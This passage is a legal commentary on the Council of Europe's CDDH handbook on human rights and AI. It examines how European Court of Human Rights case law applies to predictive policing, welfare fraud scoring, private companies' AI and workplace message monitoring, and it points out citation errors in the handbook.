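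The CDDH cites *Akgün* for the rule that suspicion must rest on "verifiable and objective facts" (§ 111), and warns that the output of an opaque predictive policing system may not meet this standard. This is one of its better analogies, because an unexplained score, like the document in *Akgün*, gives the judge a conclusion without the facts behind it.

Making the score explainable would still not be enough. *Akgün* was about something a man had allegedly already done, whereas a predictive system estimates what someone might do. Article 5 allows detention to prevent an offence, and in *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018) the Court accepted that police could hold football supporters for several hours to stop a brawl. But the offence must be concrete and specific, particularly as to place, time and potential victims. A prediction that a man is likely to commit violence within two years does not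 identify a specific place, time or victim, however clearly it is explained. The CDDH cites the Danish judgment in footnote 190, but only on the reasoning of detention orders.

The second ByLock case is *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), a judgment of the Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation. A Turkish court had sentenced Yalçınkaya, a teacher, to more than six years in prison for membership of a terrorist organisation, and his alleged use of ByLock was the decisive evidence. He asked for the raw data the intelligence service had obtained from the app's server and for an independent examination of it. The Grand Chamber accepted that there might be good reasons to withhold such data, but the Turkish courts had given none and had not offered him another real opportunity to test the evidence, so the trial breached Article 6. It also breached Article 7, which prohibits punishment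 without law, because the courts had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of the offence, including the intent it requires.

Neither the handbook's chapter on justice nor its chapter on policing cites *Yalçınkaya*. This is a serious omission because the judgment supplies much of what *Sigurður Einarsson* lacks, since the Court found a violation and the disputed data was the basis for the conviction. Officials could also have learned from the Article 7 finding, in which the Court condemned a domestic court for letting one digital indicator settle the question of guilt. Yalçınkaya wanted the server records behind a factual allegation, so a defendant's claim to see the personal data that produced their score would not go very far beyond the judgment, though a claim to inspect the model's training data or code would go further.

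### Postcodes, statistics and the burden of proof

Discrimination can be direct, when an authority treats people differently because of a characteristic such as ethnicity, or indirect, when a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without justification. The CDDH takes the concept of indirect discrimination from *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007). Czech schools used psychological tests to decide which children to send to special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. In Ostrava, about half of all Roma pupils were in special schools, compared with 1.8% of other pupils. Every child took the same kind of test, and parents had signed consent forms. The Court found indirect discrimination without requiring proof of intent. It noted that the tests had been designed for the majority population and might therefore be biased.

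A postcode used in a fraud model can act as a proxy for ethnicity, which the CDDH warns about in § 48, and can have much the same effect as the tests in *D.H.* The CDDH cites no judgment on proxies in software, but *D.H.* shows how to prove the harm by comparing results between groups. The Court accepted that the Ostrava figures might not be wholly reliable but still found that they revealed a trend. It then required the government to show that the difference had nothing to do with ethnic origin.

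*D.H.* would therefore have been the natural authority for § 185, where the CDDH suggests that the burden of proof may shift to the authorities when people challenge AI decisions. The CDDH reasons that the Court has shifted the burden where only the authorities know the facts, which would "arguably" be true of AI, or where discrimination is extremely hard to prove. Yet footnote 344 does not cite *D.H.* Its first two sources are *Salman v. Turkey* (2000) and *Anguelova v. Bulgaria*, both about people who died after police had detained them.

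In those cases the Court presumed that the state was responsible because the person was injured while under the complete control of the police. The injury was undisputed, and healthy people do not normally die in police custody. The same presumption does not apply when a benefit is stopped, since agencies lawfully stop benefits every day. If exclusive knowledge were enough, the state would have to disprove nearly every complaint about its internal decisions, which the Court has never required.

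The footnote's other two sources are more relevant. In *Cînţa v. Romania* (2020), the courts had restricted a father's contact with his daughter, citing his mental illness. The other source is a decision on disabled children's education under the Social Charter. Both involve discrimination, where the burden of proof shifts once the complainant has produced evidence of unequal treatment. *Glukhin* would also have helped, because the Court accepted an allegation about facial recognition even though the police had left no records to prove it. Officials should therefore read § 185 to mean that the burden can shift once the claimant has produced some evidence, but not simply because the system belongs to the state.

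The difficulty is that the agency usually holds the statistics. In § 183 the CDDH says that authorities should investigate alleged discrimination effectively and independently. It cites *Basu v. Germany* (2022), in which the Court found a violation because no independent body had examined a complaint of racial profiling during an identity check on a train. The Court has not said so, but an effective investigation of a scoring system would have to compare its results across groups, since investigators could hardly tell otherwise whether those results were discriminatory.

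### Two national rulings on welfare systems

The CDDH also uses two decisions by national courts, which do not bind Strasbourg. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from many public bodies to flag people for possible welfare fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the Convention. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, and the law did not require the authorities to tell people that the system had flagged them. The court therefore could not check whether the interference was proportionate, or whether the system discriminated against residents of the poorer districts where the authorities used it. (It gave judgment on 5 February 2020. The handbook's date, 6 March, seems to be that of the English translation.)

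Of the cases in the handbook, the SyRI case comes closest to a ruling against a scoring system under the Convention. It shows how a government's secrecy can count against it under the three-part test, even if the formal burden of proof does not shift. It is uncertain whether the system was AI, because the government denied that it used deep learning and the court could not verify this.

The handbook wrongly cites *Johnson*, the British case, as an example of AI. Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, counts the wages a claimant receives in each monthly assessment period. Four working mothers were sometimes paid early because of a weekend or holiday, so two wages counted in one period and none in the next, and their benefit fluctuated. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the minister's failure to fix this was irrational. The computer applied a calculation laid down in regulations,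 which is what § 8 excludes, but footnote 345 describes the system as "an AI system making benefit and welfare decisions". The footnote also wrongly combines the Court of Appeal's citation with the case numbers and link for the High Court's 2019 judgment.

The court decided this under English administrative law, not the Convention, but the case is still instructive for a reason the CDDH does not give. The mothers could win because the rule was public, so their lawyers could work through the calculation and show where it went wrong. They would have had much less to base their arguments on if the agency had used a trained model and kept its workings secret.

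### A risk score and a stopped benefit

Suppose a city's welfare office uses a program trained on past fraud cases. The program gives a single mother on housing benefit a score of 87 out of 100, partly because of her postcode and low electricity use. An official stops her payments the same day and sends her a letter that mentions "irregularities".

Under Article 6 she can demand an independent tribunal that can decide whether she is entitled to the money, and she can demand to see and answer the evidence against her. If the office relies on the score itself, she can cite *Yalçınkaya* by analogy, although states have more latitude in civil cases than in criminal ones. The office could avoid that argument by saying that the score only prompted a check and that the decision rests on a discrepancy in her bank statements. How the program selected her would then be background material, like the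 Clearwell folders. Given *Sigurður Einarsson*, her lawyer should make a formal and specific request to the tribunal for her score, the data behind it and the factors that raised it.

Article 8 lets her challenge the use of her electricity records, and SyRI is a persuasive precedent. But the tribunal may only have power to decide her entitlement, in which case Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, matters. In *Sigurður Einarsson*, the prosecution had also recorded calls between two defendants and their lawyers. The European Court of Human Rights held that a criminal appeal was not an effective remedy for that breach of privacy, but it rejected the complaints because the men could sue for damages in the civil courts. She too might have to bring a second case before applying to the Court.

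Her benefit can also count as a possession under Article 1 of Protocol No. 1, the right to property, if she still meets the legal conditions for it. In *Moskal v. Poland* (2009), the authorities withdrew a pension they had granted by mistake. The Court found a violation, partly because the applicant had lost her only income practically overnight. The mother here has a stronger case if the office was wrong about her, since, unlike Moskal, she was entitled to the money all along.

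For a claim under Article 14, she needs figures showing that the program flags a group such as Roma or migrant families far more often than others. If she obtains them, *D.H.* requires the authorities to justify the difference. The official's signature on the letter would not be enough to do so. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores without knowing the reasons for the scores, and the CDDH notes that such reviewers tended to fall back on ethnic stereotypes (footnote 342). Article 5 would help her only if the fraud allegation led to her arrest, in which case the police would need more than her score of 87 to justify it.

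The city's best answer is *Stec and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2006). The UK paid an allowance to people whose earnings had fallen after an injury at work, and reduced it at state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. The Court found no discrimination. It said it would generally respect a state's choices in economic and social policy unless they were "manifestly without reasonable foundation", and the CDDH repeats this in § 178. The city can argue that money is limited, that fraud takes it from people in need, and that where to look for fraud is a policy choice of this kind. That argument may well succeed if the program disadvantages only people in certain postcodes, and the postcodes are not a proxy for ethnicity or another protected characteristic.

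A defence based on *Stec* is weaker if the postcodes stand in for ethnicity, because the state's margin then shrinks and it needs "very weighty reasons" (§ 178). In *J.D. and A. v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the Court also limited the lenient test it had applied in *Stec*. In discrimination cases, the test now covers only transitional measures meant to correct an old inequality, such as the unequal pension ages in *Stec*. The CDDH cites the 2019 judgment in footnote 333, but not for this limit. The latitude in *Stec* also concerned who should qualify for an allowance. It gives a city room to set strict conditions for housing benefit, but it is a poor defence for wrongly telling a woman that she does not meet them.

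## The state's duty to protect people from private uses of AI

The Convention does not bind companies, so a bank that uses software to score loan applicants is in a different legal position from a welfare office that scores claimants. According to § 60 of the Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nobody can take a business to the Court in Strasbourg, but people may be able to bring a claim against a state that breached its positive obligations by failing to prevent or deal with the harm the business caused.

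This limit matters less when a company does the state's own work. If a city owns the firm that runs its fraud software, or uses the firm as its agent, the firm's conduct may count as the city's (footnote 116).

### What an applicant has to prove

The best-known test comes from *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A London teacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The school and the police knew about his behaviour for months before he shot Ahmet and killed the boy's father. The Court said that a state breaches the right to life if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and did not take reasonable measures within their powers. The family lost on this point because the evidence did not show that the police should have recognised such a risk. (Footnote 63 of the handbook cites § 115 of the judgment, which states the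 general duty. The test is in § 116.)

Applicants must also connect the state's failure to the harm. In *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002), a Scottish court had convicted a man of sexually abusing his partner's daughters and put him on probation. Social services did not check whether he was still living with the family, and the abuse went on. The Court found it enough that the authorities had failed to take available measures with "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". The children did not have to prove that proper monitoring would have stopped him. The CDDH repeats this test in § 61, and it would help people harmed by software. A woman rejected by a biased recruitment program would struggle to prove that an audit would have got her the job, but she might show that it had a real prospect of exposing the bias.

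The *Osman* duty is of limited use against AI, because a regulator will rarely know which individual a program is about to harm. The Court also recognises a broader duty to have adequate rules in place before harm occurs. That duty does not depend on an identified victim, so it is the one that matters for most commercial AI. The CDDH mentions both duties in § 37 without explaining the difference.

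### From tanneries to software

The CDDH bases much of its account of this duty on cases about pollution and industrial accidents. In *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), a company ran an unlicensed plant for treating tannery waste twelve metres from Gregoria López Ostra's home, and the fumes made people ill. In *Fadeyeva v. Russia* (2005), Nadezhda Fadeyeva lived about 450 metres from a privately owned steelworks, inside a buffer zone where Russian law allowed no housing. The Russian courts put her on a waiting list for a new flat, with little hope of getting one. The European Court found a breach of Article 8 in both cases because the authorities had not struck a fair balance between the residents' interests and those of the local economy.

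*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) was about the right to life. Experts had warned in 1991 that methane might explode at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. The authorities did not act, and in 1993 an explosion killed 39 people in the slum below. The Court said that rules for dangerous activities must cover licensing, operation and supervision, and must include procedures for identifying shortcomings. The CDDH quotes the requirement for these procedures when it discusses business in § 68. Public authorities were responsible for the tip, but the Court said the duty applied to any activity, "whether public or not", that could endanger life.

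Other cases concern information and planning. Forty women who lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory brought *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998). An accident at the factory had put 150 people in hospital with arsenic poisoning. The Court found a breach of Article 8 because the authorities had not given the women the information they needed to assess the risk of staying. *Taşkın and Others v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a gold mine that used cyanide. The CDDH cites it in § 68 for the duty to study the effects of an activity before allowing it. The Court stated that duty, but the mine had already undergone an impact study, and Turkey lost mainly because the authorities let the mine operate after the country's highest administrative court had ruled against its permit.

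In § 67, the CDDH says that the question in *Fadeyeva*, whether the state could reasonably have been expected to act, "could apply" to a failure to address "algorithmic bias" or opaque AI decision-making.

One weakness of the analogy is that fumes in someone's home plainly affect a Convention right, whereas the Convention contains no right to a loan, an insurance policy or a job. Losing a job can affect private life seriously enough to come under Article 8, but a rejected application will often fall outside it, in which case the applicant has no Convention right for the state to protect.

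Proof is also harder in AI cases than it was for Fadeyeva, who could rely on official measurements and on legal limits for each pollutant. Few European laws limit the gap between two ethnic groups' acceptance rates in recruitment software. People rejected by the same program are also usually strangers to one another, unlike Fadeyeva's neighbours, who knew they were breathing the same air.

However, the Court has been flexible about proof. It accepted indirect evidence that pollution had damaged Fadeyeva's health. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), it found a breach even though a father could not prove that cyanide from a gold mine had worsened his son's asthma, because the risk was serious and the authorities had not assessed it properly. Software is in one respect easier to test than air, because an inspector can submit the same job application twice under different names and compare the results,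 if the company or the law allows it.

The analogy works best for AI that can injure people, such as a program that controls a chemical plant or reads scans in a private hospital. It is hardly needed for the hospital, since states must already have rules that make public and private hospitals protect patients' lives (§ 167). But the state would not normally be responsible if the program missed one tumour. In *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017), the Court held that a doctor's error does not by itself make the state responsible if the state has adequate rules and enforces them.

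*Danilenkov and Others v. Russia* (2009) is a closer precedent for biased AI than any of the pollution cases. A private port company in Kaliningrad moved members of a dockers' union to worse-paid teams after a strike. The Russian civil courts told them that only a criminal prosecution could establish discrimination, which meant proving a manager's intent beyond reasonable doubt. The European Court held that Russia had failed to protect the union members. A state would be in much the same position if it let people challenge a biased program only by proving that someone had meant it to discriminate, at least where a Convention right such as union membership is at stake. The CDDH cites the case in footnote 432, but only for the point that discrimination against union members may discourage others from joining.

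### Harm spread across a population

In § 159 the CDDH admits that it is hard to prove how an AI system affected an election, especially where the harm is "diffuse and collective". The Grand Chamber had already dealt with diffuse harm on a very large scale in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), which the handbook does not mention.

Four women and an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which exposes older people to dangerous heatwaves. The Court rejected the four women's Article 8 complaints because climate change had not affected them intensely enough to make them victims. But it let the association sue on its members' behalf, and found that Switzerland had breached Article 8 because its climate law had critical gaps. Switzerland had not set a carbon budget or an equivalent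 limit on its emissions, and it had missed an earlier target. No single country can stop global warming, but the Court again required only that the missing measures could have had a real prospect of mitigating the harm.

An organisation representing tenants or job applicants could use this judgment to argue that a state must regulate a risk before anyone can prove an individual loss, but the argument would face serious objections. The Court relied on a strong scientific consensus and on targets that states had accepted in climate treaties, and nothing comparable exists for biased software. It also tied the association's right to sue to special features of climate change, such as its effect on future generations. Finally, it declined to apply its pollution case law directly to climate change because the causes and effects were too different, and there is at least as much reason for caution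 in applying that case law to AI. *KlimaSeniorinnen* therefore strengthens the case for a duty to regulate AI only modestly, and it does little to resolve who may sue.

*Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025) is closer to AI. Three people who were members of parliament when they applied complained under Article 3 of Protocol No. 1, which protects the right to free elections. They argued that the government had not properly investigated reports of Russian interference in British democracy and had no effective legal framework to prevent it. The Court accepted that hostile interference could require a state to act, but found no violation. The government's first response had shortcomings, but two parliamentary committees had investigated thoroughly, and Parliament had since passed new laws on elections, national security and online safety. The state had a wide margin of appreciation,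 and any remaining failings were not serious enough to impair the essence of the right.

The Court also found no clear consensus on what specific action states must take against disinformation, and noted the danger to free expression if they go too far. The CDDH reports this fairly in § 151. But it cites *Bradshaw* in four footnotes without saying that the applicants lost. An official who reads in § 152 that a state "may be required to take specific measures to protect itself" could easily think the Court had required such measures.

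The CDDH is much firmer in § 148, where it says that deceptive political deepfakes "should be prohibited and sanctioned". Its source is a 2024 declaration by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. A state may well be free to pass such a ban. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the Court allowed a ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, partly to stop wealthy groups from dominating debate. But that judgment does not oblige states to restrict political speech, and after *Bradshaw* a voter would struggle to show that the Convention requires a law against deepfakes.

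### How firmly the CDDH states the duty

The wording on companies varies a good deal, and the firmest statements have no case law behind them.

| Paragraph | Wording | Source given there |
|---|---|---|
| § 65 | States "have an obligation" to protect people through "mandatory human rights due diligence obligations", regulation and oversight | None |
| § 67 | States "should consider" whether oversight is adequate; the duty to act "could apply" to bias | None, though the test comes from *Fadeyeva* |
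| § 72 | States "generally enjoy a wide margin of appreciation" in choosing how to act | None for the general rule; judgments for its limits |
| § 85 | States should "encourage or, where appropriate, require" due diligence | A 2016 recommendation by the Committee of Ministers |
| § 222 | Employers "must justify" surveillance as necessary and proportionate | None |

Human rights due diligence means that a company looks for ways its activities might harm people, prevents what harm it can and addresses the rest (§ 82). Some states have made it compulsory for large companies, as France did in 2017. Compulsory due diligence may be good policy for AI, but the judgments in this chapter require effective protection and generally leave the method to the state. A state could instead license certain systems or give a regulator power to inspect them. Paragraphs 65 and 72 are also hard to reconcile, because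 a state with a wide choice of means cannot be bound to choose due diligence.

Officials should therefore treat the general duty to protect in § 65 as law and the word "mandatory" as a recommendation. The non-binding text cited in § 85 is weaker than § 65 because it lets states decide when encouragement is enough. That text also predates the current debate on AI, and the CDDH added the reference to the "AI lifecycle".

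The margin narrows, however, when a measure affects a particularly intimate part of private life (§ 72), and the handbook extends this to AI systems that pose serious risks (§ 73). For the first point it cites *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), which footnote 148 misdates to 2033. The residents in that case challenged night flights at Heathrow and lost because the Court did not consider disturbed sleep intimate enough to narrow the margin. A narrow margin would be easier to justify for software that infers a person's sexuality from shopping habits than it was for aircraft noise.

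### When an employer reads staff messages

The case law on workplace monitoring is far more specific. Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer in Bucharest whose employer asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for just over a week, and when he denied using the account for personal messages, it produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. The company dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

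In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the Grand Chamber held by eleven votes to six that Romania had breached Article 8. The employer was private, so the Court considered whether the national courts had adequately protected Mr Bărbulescu. They had not established whether the company had told him beforehand that it might read his messages, and they had not properly examined its reasons for the monitoring or the alternatives to it. The Court listed six factors for national authorities to consider, which the CDDH summarises in footnote 400.

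The Council of Europe's March 2025 compilation of comments reproduces an earlier draft of this passage. The draft applied the requirements of lawfulness, legitimate aim and necessity both to the state's own conduct and to its duty to protect employees from private employers. A footnote quoted the Court's remark that there was no European consensus on the subject and that few states had explicitly regulated it. In the final § 211, the CDDH instead says that states "may also be obliged" to secure privacy between individuals, having regard to a "fair balance". This wording is weaker but more accurate, since the Court usually looks for such a balance when the employer is private. The final text moves the point that employers and workers may negotiate such matters from the footnote into the paragraph. It leaves out the remark about the lack of consensus, which explains why states have a wide margin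 of appreciation.

Germany's requests in the same compilation were more practical. It asked the drafters to group workplace and performance management under "algorithmic management", which they did in § 207. It also asked for a warning that AI might reduce the importance of human skills, but § 209 contains no such warning.

Suppose an insurance company uses a language model to analyse every message its staff send on the office chat and give each employee a weekly "loyalty" score. Mara's score drops sharply after she tells a colleague that she is being treated for depression and wants to join a union, and the company dismisses her. The labour court rejects her claim because the company owns the chat system. The six factors would apply as follows.

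1. **Notice.** The staff rules say that the company "may monitor IT systems". Bărbulescu knew that personal use was banned, but that did not amount to notice of how far the monitoring went. Mara can argue that the company had to tell her in advance that software would read her messages and score her.
2. **Extent and intrusiveness.** The model reads the content of every message, with no time limit. The company can reply that no manager saw them. The Court has not decided how much that counts in a workplace, but the score reveals something about the messages even to a manager who never opens them.
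3. **Reasons.** Reading content requires a weightier justification than recording who wrote to whom. Preventing leaks of customers' medical records might be enough, but a general wish to measure loyalty probably would not.
4. **Alternatives.** If leaks are the worry, the company could scan outgoing attachments for customer data and leave ordinary conversations alone.
5. **Consequences.** Mara lost her job, the most serious result short of a criminal complaint. It also matters whether the company used the results for the purpose it had announced.
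6. **Safeguards.** The company should have prevented managers from getting at the content of messages without prior notice to staff. A useful further safeguard, which the Court did not specify, would be a chance for Mara to contest the score.

Mara would have a strong case in Strasbourg because the labour court considered almost none of this. Her claim about the union could also rely on *Danilenkov*. If the labour court had weighed all six factors carefully and still sided with the company, the European Court would be much less likely to intervene. The state would not lose merely because it had no law on AI at work, since § 211 gives it a wide margin on whether to legislate.

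The Court has already adapted the *Bărbulescu* factors to video surveillance, in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019). A supermarket had secretly filmed its cashiers for ten days because stock worth thousands of euros was disappearing every month. The Court found no violation of Article 8, even though the cashiers had not been warned of the hidden cameras, because the employer reasonably suspected serious misconduct. (The judgment dates from 17 October 2019, as in footnote 403, not November, as in footnote 387.) Mara's employer had no such suspicion, but the case makes it very likely that the Court would apply the same factors to AI.

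None of the six factors directly addresses accuracy, which is important for AI because a loyalty score is a guess about what someone thinks, whereas Bărbulescu's transcript showed what he had written. A court could consider accuracy under safeguards or consequences, and should, because an unreliable score can hardly justify dismissing anyone.

### The company's own rights

To test the score, Mara's lawyer will want to know how the model works, and the company will probably call that a trade secret. The handbook notes that companies have Convention rights too, including freedom of expression and the right to property, which covers intellectual property (§ 74). They can also bring complaints to the Court (§ 24). An insurer could therefore sue the state in Strasbourg for forcing it to reveal its model, although Mara could never sue the insurer there.

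For intellectual property, the CDDH cites *Anheuser-Busch Inc. v. Portugal* (2007). The American brewer had applied to register "Budweiser" as a trade mark in Portugal. The Court held that even the application was a possession, but the company lost because the Portuguese courts had not acted arbitrarily in preferring a Czech rival's claim. The case shows that a company can invoke the right to property, but it gives little guidance on when secrecy should prevail over someone else's right to information. On that question, the handbook advises courts and regulators to "carefully weigh" the interests (§ 75). It is more definite in § 77, which states that trade secrets should not be used to obstruct accountability, but that paragraph relies on a non-binding recommendation from 2020.

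The CDDH cites *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013) in § 66 for the public's right to information, but overlooks it in its discussion of trade secrets, where it would be a better authority. Of these cases, it is the closest to a dispute over a secret formula that affects people's safety. The applicants were divers who had worked for private companies in the North Sea oil industry and suffered lasting injuries. The companies used different tables to decide how quickly divers could return to normal pressure. Faster tables saved money, and the companies treated them as business secrets. The Court held that Norway had breached Article 8 because the authorities had not ensured that the divers received essential information about the risks.

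*Vilnes* would support a patient who wanted to know the error rate of a diagnostic program, because a wrong diagnosis can cause physical injury. It applies less directly to Mara, who needs evidence for a lawsuit. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the other side may see. The Convention does not prescribe this procedure, but a labour court could use it to examine the score without publishing the model.
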